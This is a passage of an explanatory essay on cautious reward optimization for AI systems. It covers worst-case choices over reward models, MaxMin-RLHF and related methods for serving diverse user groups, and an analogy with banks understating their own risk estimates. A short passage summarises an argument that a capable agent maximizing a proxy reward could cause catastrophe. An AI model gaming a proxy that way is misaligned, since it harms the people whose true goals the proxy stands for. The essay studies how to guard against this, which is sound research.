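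Liu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose r. In each of five simulated tasks, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for managing blood glucose. Their method had better worst-case results than an earlier method with a similar distance penalty, and it also did better than a reward ensemble on a language-model task. These comparisons favor their method because it optimizes the worst case directly. On two of the tasks, they also scored the policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards. Their method had a higher average and less variation than the earlier method across a wide range of correlations.

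They also tried a narrower set, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The resulting policy did best when the worst-case reward used those features, but its performance declined when the reward used features it hadn't seen in training. The policy from the wider set was barely affected.

Sometimes it is best to keep the default. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Without that information, the agent would do better to follow a policy that ignores the proxy. The paper also proves that, for any amount of information, there is some proxy containing that much that a sufficiently limited agent can use to improve on the status quo. Limiting the agent's capabilities is therefore an alternative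 to making it ignore the proxy.

But a default isn't automatically safe. Although a robot can avoid the lava by staying where it is, a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. A designer who widens the set therefore has to check what the chooser will do when no option looks good enough.

Another option is to narrow the set with new evidence when the decision depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be essential, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the true reward once the uncertainty starts to matter. If the shortest route crosses lava and the detour is long, the robot only needs to ask about lava, not about everything the designer wants.

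## Whose worst case is it: uncertainty about one reward or conflict between people?

The robot that drives around lava plans for the worst of several possible rewards because it doesn't know which one its designer meant. A system that serves several people and tries to help whoever is worst off can use the same formula, maximizing the minimum over reward models. Under the epistemic reading, the models are competing guesses about one true reward, while under the distributive reading each model represents what a different person or group wants, so all of them can be right at once.

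Here are three policies and their scores on two models:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Minimum | Average with 90% of the weight on model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 5.7 |

Maximizing the mean selects A, and maximizing the minimum selects B. If the models are guesses and model 1 is 90 percent likely to be right, A is worth 9 on average. Choosing B then gives up 5 points on average to protect against a 10 percent chance that model 1 is wrong. A has the highest average when model 1 is more than 43 percent likely to be right, C when it is between 33 and 43 percent, and B below that. Maximizing the minimum selects B in every case because it doesn't use the probabilities.

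Data showing which model is right would remove the reason for caution. The chooser would take A if model 1 is right and B if model 2 is. If the models are equally likely, waiting for the data raises the average from 5 to 7. But a chooser who looks only at the minimum has no reason to wait, because the worst case is 4 either way.

If model 1 instead measures how well Ann does and model 2 how well Ben does, more data would only confirm that A gives Ben nothing. If 90 percent of users are like Ann, A still averages 9, but one user in ten is certain to get nothing. How much that matters is a moral question, which better estimates can't answer. Some remedies also exist only when the scores belong to different people. If points were money, Ann could take A and give Ben 5, which would leave both better off than under B. The system could also give A to Ann and B to Ben.

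### Caution about one truth

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) starts from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for guessing the color of a ball drawn from one of them. People tend to be indifferent between the colors but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability explains this, because if black is less than 50 percent likely in urn B, red must be more than 50 percent likely. But if someone thinks the share of black balls in urn B could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, and judges each bet by its worst case, a bet on either color is worth $30 with urn B and $50 with urn A.

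They prove that a chooser behaves this way, ranking options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions, exactly when the chooser's preferences satisfy five axioms:

- The chooser can rank any two options, and the rankings never run in a circle.
- If one option is at least as good as another however the world turns out, the chooser ranks it at least as high.
- If one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst beats the middle one, and some other mixture loses to it.
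- Mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change their ranking. This is certainty independence.
- If the chooser is indifferent between two options, a random choice between them is at least as good as either. This is uncertainty aversion.

Classical theory has a stronger version of the fourth axiom, which allows mixing with any option, and urn B shows why that is too strong. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between betting on black and red wins half the time whatever the urn contains. Mixing the two bets can therefore change a ranking because it hedges against the urn's unknown contents, which mixing with a sure outcome can't do.

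The theorem also supports the principle of minimizing the maximum risk, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced, according to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics. Wald wrote in 1950 that such a solution generally seems reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution or doesn't know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their axioms imply his rule if the set contains every distribution that the statistical problem allows.

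The axioms don't determine how large the set should be. Taking the plain minimum over two models is the same as allowing every probability from 0 to 100 percent that model 1 is right. If the set runs only from 80 to 100 percent, A's worst case is 8, C's is 5.4 and B's is 4, so the cautious chooser takes A. Much of the objection to the minimum is therefore to using an unreasonably wide set.

Other critics reject the rule itself. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on alternatives to the minimum, describes Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which weighs the worst case against the best. This rule picks A when the worst case gets less than 57 percent of the weight, B when it gets more than two thirds, and C in between.

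Economists have also questioned certainty independence. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) explains that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini weakened it in 2006, because an option diluted with enough of a sure outcome carries almost no ambiguity. The weaker axiom allows more rules, including the one from the section on language models, in which an adversary is penalized for changing the probabilities. With two equally likely models and β = 5, A has a pessimistic value of 2.8 under this rule, so B's sure 4 is better. If both options are diluted with a 90 percent chance of getting 0, A is worth 0.48 and B 0.40, so A is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule doesn't allow this switch.

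### Fairness between people

The best-known argument for the distributive minimum comes from the philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes his thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing facts about themselves such as their age, sex and religion. Rawls contends that they would first choose equal basic rights and then the difference principle, which permits an inequality only if removing it would make the worst-off people even worse off.

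The veil turns a conflict between people into uncertainty about who one will be. The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone with an equal chance of being anybody should maximize the average, which in the example means choosing A. Rawls replied that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning those odds, so they are like someone betting on urn B. But the uncertainty ends when the veil lifts, and Ben still has to live with their choice.

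Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions and ranked rights above any minimum. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has a simpler egalitarian rule that maximizes the lowest utility anyone gets, regardless of how much others lose. Between (100, 100, 3) and (5, 5, 4) for three people, it picks the second, so two people lose 95 points each and the third gains one. It would make the same choice if a million people each lost 95 points. The rule also gives the most influence to whoever is hardest to please.

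### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the egalitarian rule to language models. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, which in effect averages the groups' preferences in proportion to their numbers. They prove a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the policy that would be best for a given group. The bound is proportional to

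distinctness of the group's preferences × (1 − the group's share of the data)

They call this an impossibility result because a small group with unusual preferences is bound to be poorly served. But no training method can make a single policy ideal for two groups that want different things. The theorem therefore shows that at least one group must get a policy that isn't ideal for it, and the choice to optimize for the worst-off group rests on the egalitarian rule.

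Their method has two stages:

1. Start with several reward models. Assign each person to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on the people assigned to it, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
2. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, after the usual KL penalty. Improve the policy for that group with a PPO update, then look for the worst-off group again.

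In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated users wanted positive movie reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the users. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70.4 to 42 percent, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often each trained model beat the original Tulu2-7B in GPT-4's judgment. Each of the three data sets had a group A and a group B, and B was the minority when the ratio was uneven.

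| Training | Set 1: A | Set 1: B | Set 2: A | Set 2: B | Set 3: A | Set 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where it leads by 1 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, though MaxMin-RLHF was ahead in all six columns. The algorithm sorted every user into the correct group after four rounds, but the training data had two clear-cut groups, and real users are unlikely to divide so neatly.

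### When the minority is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the worst-off group is also small. They repeated the movie-review experiment with different minority shares, and the minority needed about 20 percent of the data to get close to parity. MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum over estimated rewards, and it estimates a small group's reward from that group's labels alone. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 labels, the margin of error for its reward is about ten times as wide as it would be with all 10,000.

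Their alternative assumes that groups share some values. It learns a common set of features from everyone's labels and then learns how each group weights them. In their tests the minority's tastes overlapped with the majority's, since both wanted short movie reviews or correct math answers to some extent. The table shows the minority's average score:

| Minority's share | Movie reviews: MaxMin | Movie reviews: shared features | Math: MaxMin | Math: shared features |
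|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On movie reviews, sharing features helped at every size, though a policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808. On math, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15 percent, but its scores rose and fell as the minority grew, so some of the differences may be noise. The theory is more optimistic than the experiments. Its margin of error depends on the total number of labels, but only a group's own labels can show how that group weights the shared features.

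The algorithm that Mukherjee and colleagues analyze uses both kinds of pessimism. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from every group's estimated reward, then maximizes the lowest result across the groups. The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group counts as worst off, but separate penalties could. If two groups both average 5 under a policy, but the margin is 0.1 for the larger group and 1.0 for the smaller one, their lower bounds are 4.9 and 4.0. The system would then favor the smaller group because its reward is less certain, even though the two groups are equally well off.

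Identifying the worst-off group also takes data. In their bound, the number of labels needed can grow with the fourth power of 1/gap, where the gap measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the others. At that rate, a gap half as large requires 16 times as many labels.

### Keeping several policies, or mixing them

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that produces a set of Pareto-optimal policies instead of choosing one, so each user could get a policy that suits them. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for someone without being worse for someone else. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, but a policy with scores of (3, 3) would not be, because B is better for both people.

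The method treats every recorded comparison as a separate test. It applies the tests in random order, keeping only the candidate policies that pass each one and skipping any test that no remaining candidate passes. When two comparisons contradict each other, the earlier one takes precedence, so different orders favor different people. The method then repeats the process with new orders and small random changes to the surviving policies. It doesn't require knowing who made which comparison or how many groups there are.

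They prove that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal on the comparisons, provided the labels contain no noise. This assumption removes the uncertainty about what people prefer. With real labels, a careless click looks the same as a considered choice by a very small group. If everyone has to share one policy, finding a set of policies also leaves open how to weigh the groups' interests against each other.

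Another approach is to train one policy for each preference and mix them. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) proves that, once the rewards are on a common scale, the best policy for the worst-off preference is a weighted geometric average of the individual policies. For example, if two policies give three answers probabilities of (80%, 15%, 5%) and (5%, 15%, 80%), their normalized equal-weight geometric average is (36%, 27%, 36%). The second answer, the compromise, rises from 15 to 27 percent because neither policy gives it a very low probability. An ordinary average would leave it at 15 percent.

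The proof replaces the minimum over preferences with a minimum over the weights on them, so the weights play the same mathematical role as the worst probability in Gilboa and Schmeidler's set. Mixing the policies needs no further reinforcement learning, but the developer has to keep them all in memory.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three qualities of an assistant's answers: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With a strong KL penalty (β = 0.5), the mixture's lowest win rate against the starting model was 53.1 percent, compared with 46.1 for MaxMin-RLHF and 50.0 for Reward Soups, which averages the models' parameters. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the figures were 46.3, 44.6 and 44.8, in the same order, and all three methods, including the mixture, lost to the starting model on helpfulness. The MaxMin-RLHF runs also used public reward models that the mixture didn't, so the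 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method combines preferences.

### Disagreement that isn't error

Developers can easily mistake uncertainty about one reward for conflict between people, or the reverse, because reward models can disagree in either case. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean facts that affect people's preferences but that the learner can't see. Whether someone is left-handed, for example, affects which side they want a robot to hand them things from.

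If 60 percent of people prefer answer X and 40 percent prefer Y, every member of an ensemble trained on all the labels will learn a mild preference for X. With enough data, the members agree almost perfectly, so the penalty for uncertainty nearly vanishes even though the people still disagree. If each member instead learns from different people, their conflict appears as disagreement between members, and more data won't shrink it. Penalizing that disagreement steers the policy toward answers that nobody objects to. That may be a good choice, but it is a decision about fairness, not a correction for error. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which treats all disagreement between annotators as error.

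One way to tell uncertainty about one reward from conflict between people is to check whether knowing who made a comparison helps predict its result. Who gets each reward also matters when rewards add up over several steps. Suppose step 1 gives group 1 a point and group 2 nothing. If step 2 does the same, the totals are 2 and 0, and if it does the reverse, each group's total is 1. A model that records only the spread of opinion at each step can't distinguish these outcomes.

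### What the scores have to share

As with the lava robot's candidate rewards, the minimum depends on where each model puts its zero. If every score on model 2 rises by 5, the policies score (10, 5), (4, 9) and (6, 8), and C has the highest minimum instead of B. When the models are guesses about one truth, this shift should not change the choice, because the zero is arbitrary. If the scores belong to people, the shift may mean that Ben was better off to begin with, which is a good reason to choose differently.

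Wang and colleagues handle this by subtracting from each reward

β × log(average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's answers)

Suppose β = 1 and there are two equally likely answers. Model 1 scores them 10 and 12, and model 2 scores them 3 and 1. Without the adjustment, model 2 gives the lower score for both answers, so only its scores count. With the adjustment, the scores are −1.43 and 0.57 on model 1, and 0.57 and −1.43 on model 2, so each model gives the lower score for one answer.

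The adjustment moves zero but doesn't change the size of a point. If the models are guesses at one reward, a developer can check how well both predict the same people's choices. If they represent different groups, that check measures only how consistently each group chooses. A group that picks its favorite 99 percent of the time gets a reward difference of 4.6 between the options, and one that picks it 73 percent of the time gets 1. The first group may care more, or it may just have clearer instructions. No set of comparisons can show how much one group's point matters relative to another's.

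### Regret and coin tosses

Leonard Savage suggested minimizing the largest regret instead of maximizing the lowest score. A's regret is 0 if model 1 is right and 4 if model 2 is. B's regrets are 6 and 0, and C's are 4 and 1. A and C therefore tie at a worst regret of 4, and B, which has the highest minimum score, comes last.

For a chooser who doesn't know the truth, regret is what they lose by not knowing it. Between Ann and Ben, it is what each gives up compared with their favorite policy. B now looks worst because Ann loses 6 points under it to spare Ben a loss of 4. Minimizing regret therefore protects the person with the most to lose, who may not be the worst off. Regret doesn't depend on where each score's zero is, but comparing Ann's regret with Ben's still requires a common unit.

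Regret also depends on which options are available. *Maximin Safety* (2015), a paper on a related rule, points out that a policy's minimum score does not. Adding a fourth policy with scores of (1, 12) makes the worst regrets 12 for A, 8 for B, and 9 for both C and the new policy. B now wins, though nobody chooses the new policy. Someone unsure which model is right may accept this, because the new option shows how much is at stake if model 2 is right. If the scores belonged to different people, Ben could gain influence by naming an extravagant option that he would like. Xiao and colleagues showed that, with fixed data, worst-case regret doesn't favor caution anyway.

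As in Petrik and colleagues' work, randomizing can lower regret. Choosing A with probability 3/7 and C otherwise reduces the worst-case regret from 4 to an expected 2.3 under either model. Randomizing can also raise the minimum score. Two policies that score (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have a minimum of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average of 5 on both models.

If the models are guesses about one reward, tossing a coin guarantees an even chance of a good result, but once the chooser learns which model is right, another toss only risks a worse result. If the scores belong to Ann and Ben, a single toss gives them equal chances but leaves one of them with nothing. Over many answers, tossing a coin lets them take turns, which remains useful whatever the chooser learns.

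MaxMin-RLHF can find this solution because it averages each group's reward over all the answers before taking the minimum. Worst-case optimization over an ensemble takes the minimum for each answer separately, so it gives both policies, and any mixture of them, a value of 0.

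## What happened when banks calculated their own conservative risk estimates?

Large banks calculate cautious estimates that restrain them, and unlike whoever did the calculating in the examples so far, they gain by making the estimates less cautious. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let them use their own models to estimate how much they might lose, and the estimate determines how much equity capital, or owners' money, they must have. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Banks generally consider it an expensive way to raise funds, so a lower estimate saves them money.

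### Value at risk and the traffic-light check

A bank's 99 percent value at risk is the loss that its trading positions should exceed on only one day in 100. If daily results average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, value at risk is 233, because 1 percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Value at risk resembles a lower confidence bound with λ = 2.33, but it measures how bad a single day can be rather than uncertainty about an average, so more data would not shrink it.

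The Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, based the capital requirement for trading on value at risk. Under the rule described in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017), a bank multiplies its ten-day value at risk by 3. It usually gets the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by √10. A one-day value at risk of $100 million therefore requires about $949 million of capital.

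The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) adds a quarterly check. The bank counts its exceptions, which are the days among the last 250 on which it lost more than its value at risk. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. A bank with up to four is in the green zone and keeps the multiplier of 3. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises in steps from 3.4 to 3.85. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the multiplier is 4.

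| Days the model really covers | Reported value at risk (accurate = 100) | Green | Yellow | Red | Average capital (accurate = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 89% | 11% | 0.03% | 100 |
| 98% | 88 | 44% | 53% | 3% | 96 |
| 97% | 81 | 13% | 65% | 22% | 96 |
| 95% | 71 | 0.5% | 19% | 81% | 91 |

The zone probabilities follow from the committee's figures. The other columns assume that results follow a bell curve and that the supervisor applies every increase automatically.

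A model that covers only 98 percent of days understates value at risk by 12 percent but stays in the green zone 44 percent of the time. Even after the average penalty, a bank using it holds 4 percent less capital than it would with an accurate model. The committee set the increase for five exceptions at 0.4 because that roughly brings a 98 percent model up to the 99 percent standard, so a bank that gets caught ends up holding about as much capital as it should have held all along. The multiplier is capped at 4, so a bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter holds too little capital even in the red zone.

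Cheating is less attractive than it looks from this arithmetic, because a supervisor also investigates a bank in the red zone and can withdraw permission to use a badly flawed model. But in the yellow zone, a bank can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound. The committee acknowledged that any single cutoff that caught the inaccurate models would also flag many accurate ones.

### Losses beyond the cutoff

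Value at risk doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its cutoff, and a bank can exploit this. Suppose a position loses 1,000 on 0.9 percent of days and nothing on the others. Its 99 percent value at risk is zero, because more than 99 percent of days bring no loss. Its 97.5 percent expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5 percent of days, is 360, because the position loses 1,000 on 36 percent of those days.

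| Portfolio | 99% value at risk | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster position, loss of 1,000 | 0 | 360 |
| Disaster position, loss of 10,000 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Ordinary trading (bell curve, standard deviation 100) | 233 | 234 |
| Ordinary trading plus the loss of 1,000 | 309 | 520 |
| Ordinary trading plus the loss of 10,000 | 309 | 3,760 |

Adding the position to ordinary trading raises value at risk from 233 to 309. Disaster days take up most of the 1 percent of days on which losses may exceed the cutoff, so the cutoff has to cover more of the ordinary days. But value at risk is 309 whether the disaster costs 1,000 or 10,000.

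The traffic-light check wouldn't reliably catch the position either, because the position on its own has four or fewer exceptions in 92 percent of years. The zones depend on the number of exceptions, not their size, though a supervisor may consider how large the losses were.

Expected shortfall helps only if the model includes the rare loss. If the disaster happened on 0.1 percent of days, the expected shortfall would be 40. But 78 percent of one-year records would contain no such day, and an estimate from one of those records alone would be zero.

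### Banks with little capital reported less risk

Begley and colleagues tested whether banks understate value at risk when they are short of capital, using 497 quarterly observations from the reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An exception is a day when a bank's loss exceeds its estimated value at risk, and an accurate model should produce about 0.63 per quarter. Banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. The estimates were too cautious in calm years and much too low during the financial crisis.

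Sudden market moves probably caused many of the exceptions in the crisis. The researchers therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. A bank that started a quarter with equity one standard deviation lower had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, more than twice the overall average. Greater risk-taking alone can't explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk and still have one exception in 100 days.

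A bank's model might also get worse just when its capital falls. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green one. A bank in the yellow zone already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from understating its risk, whereas the quality of its model is unlikely to change sharply at five exceptions. The comparison probably rests on few observations, since the average bank had about two exceptions a year.

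Banks have many legitimate choices in how they calculate value at risk, and these affect the result. Reported value at risk normally rises with recent market volatility, but Begley and colleagues found that it rose less when banks had little equity. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova studied the choices themselves, such as the simulation method and the length of the historical record, and found that banks with little equity tend to choose less conservative methods.

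In January 2012, JPMorgan introduced a new value-at-risk model for the unit behind the "London Whale" trades, and a US Senate inquiry found that it cut the unit's reported value-at-risk by about half. Begley and colleagues put the loss from the trades at about $6.2 billion. By comparison, the largest capital requirement for trading at any bank in their sample was about $4.6 billion in 2008.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

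For loans, a bank that uses its own models estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. A formula from the Basel Committee adds the caution when it converts the bank's estimate into a risk weight, and the bank needs capital equal to 8 percent of the weighted loan.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened after Germany let banks use their own risk estimates to set capital requirements in 2007. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 applied to do so. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so a firm could have loans from two banks when only one bank's estimate already affected its capital requirement. For the same firm in the same year, reported default probabilities were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected capital requirements. This reduced the capital required for a typical loan by about 12.5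 to 17.5 percent.

The researchers also compared the estimates that affected capital with what happened to the borrowers:

| Estimated chance of default | Actual default rate ÷ estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from estimates | Capital from actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
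| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. The underestimates were largest for the loans that looked safest, where lowering an estimate reduces required capital the most.

Sorting loans by estimated default risk would produce some of this pattern even if every bank were honest, because the lowest estimates are the most likely to be too low by chance, as with the optimizer's curse. But chance errors alone would also make the highest estimates too high, and in the German data those were slightly too low.

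In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared 15 large banks' risk estimates for 14,870 syndicated loans, which several banks share, between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median for the same loans, and another's averaged 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. A core capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, or about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7 percent. The link was stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

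*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) tracked total risk-weighted assets, the figure against which regulators measure capital, at 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a bank got permission to use its own models, its risk-weighted assets fell by about 2.9 percent of its total assets. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without any new capital. The fall was larger among weakly capitalized banks and in countries where supervisors had weaker legal powers or oversaw more banks that used their own models. Among banks that later failed, reported risk rose beforehand only at those that hadn't switched to their own models.

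### Other explanations

Banks' estimates can differ even if no bank deliberately understates risk. A bank that has lent to a firm for years may know something that justifies a low estimate, and a selective bank will hold the loans it considers safest. Plosser and Santos checked for selectivity by looking at new loans where the bank led the syndicate, since lead banks have less freedom to opt out. The link between low capital and low estimates was even stronger for these loans. The evidence on interest rates also doesn't fit well with the idea that banks with little capital knew more. Their estimates explained less of the variation in the rates they charged, whereas better-informed estimates should explain more. But this evidence only compares banks with each other, so it doesn't show whose estimates predicted defaults better.

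Behn and colleagues discuss a version of the optimizer's curse that can occur even when banks are honest. Suppose a firm's true chance of default is 0.40 percent, and three banks estimate it with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. If the bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and wins the loan, the estimate that reaches the regulator averages 0.315 percent, or 21 percent too low. The banks' models would therefore look biased because the regulator sees only the winning bank's estimate.

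Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they doubt that it explains everything. A bank that believed its low estimates should have charged those borrowers less. But interest rates were higher on the loans whose estimates affected capital, even for the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the extra risk. The higher rates are only indirect evidence of this, since rates also depend on other things, such as how likely the loans in a portfolio are to default together.

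A simpler rule would ignore the estimates and require capital in proportion to total assets. An earlier version of *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* compared how well risk-weighted and unweighted capital ratios predicted bank failure between 2007 and 2010. For banks under the newer rules, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the unweighted ratio did better when it was high.

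Banks can game a plain ratio as well. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite research finding that banks overvalued assets linked to real estate, which makes their capital look larger by any measure. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied European regulators' 2011 review of banks' capital. Banks substantially increased their regulatory capital by reducing the adjustments that regulators apply to it, without a matching rise in book equity or a fall in risk. A flat requirement also encourages banks to pick the riskiest loans in each category, since those pay more and need no extra capital. Regulators allowed banks to use their own models partly to remove that incentive.

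### Limiting the bank's discretion

The Basel Committee's newer trading rules base capital on expected shortfall at 97.5 percent instead of value at risk at 99 percent. The two are almost equal for a bell curve, so the change mainly affects positions with rare, large losses. The rules also include a profit-and-loss test, which compares the daily results that the risk model calculates with those from the bank's pricing systems. A large gap suggests that the model leaves out something that affects the value of the positions.

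The current rulebook of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, keeps the traffic-light check, with multipliers from 1.50 to 2.00. Each multiplier is about half the old one, so the proportional penalty for exceptions is no stiffer than it was in 1996.

A 2017 package sets a minimum for estimated default probabilities on loans and adds an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the regulator's standard weights would give. Suppose a bank has two equal loans that count as 100 each under the standard weights, but as 20 and 80 under its own models. The models' total is 100, but the floor raises it to 145. The floor limits what a bank can gain from a biased model, even if supervisors don't detect the bias.

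The floor also brings back part of the old problem, because the same bank could replace its safe loan with one weighted at 65 and its requirement would still be 145. The floor raises requirements most for banks that model risk honestly and whose loans really are safe.

Behn and colleagues noted in 2021 that major jurisdictions had not yet put the package into force and that bank lobby groups were resisting it. Supervisors have also examined the models more closely. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review with more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

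### Lessons for a learned proxy

Selection can make a language model's uncertainty penalty too small in a similar way, even though the model doesn't calculate the penalty itself during training. When German loans moved to the new approach, banks' estimates for existing borrowers didn't change significantly. But in 2010, the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 1 percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before. A supervisor who checked the models only on old loans would have missed this, and a developer who checks a reward model's uncertainty only on the starting policy's answers could make the same mistake.

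The bank's closest counterpart is a developer who wants to release a high-scoring model and also chooses λ, the size of the ensemble and the data for checking it, much as a bank chooses its simulation method and historical record. Someone with no stake in the score could make those choices instead.

The output floor is more like a quantilizer than a lower bound, because it limits how far the result can depart from a crude measure that the bank's models don't affect.

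Supervisors see an actual profit or loss every trading day, in the same units as the estimate, while developers usually learn the true quality of an answer only when someone examines it carefully. Even with such a check, 250 results can be too few to reveal that a bound fails too often. If people examined 250 answers to test a 99 percent lower bound on quality, a bound that held for only 97 percent of answers would still have four or fewer failures 13 percent of the time.

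Developers have the advantage over bank supervisors in other respects. A bank knows more about its loans than its supervisor does, and it can hire lawyers and lobby for different rules. A developer can rerun training with a larger penalty and compare the results, which a supervisor cannot do with a bank.
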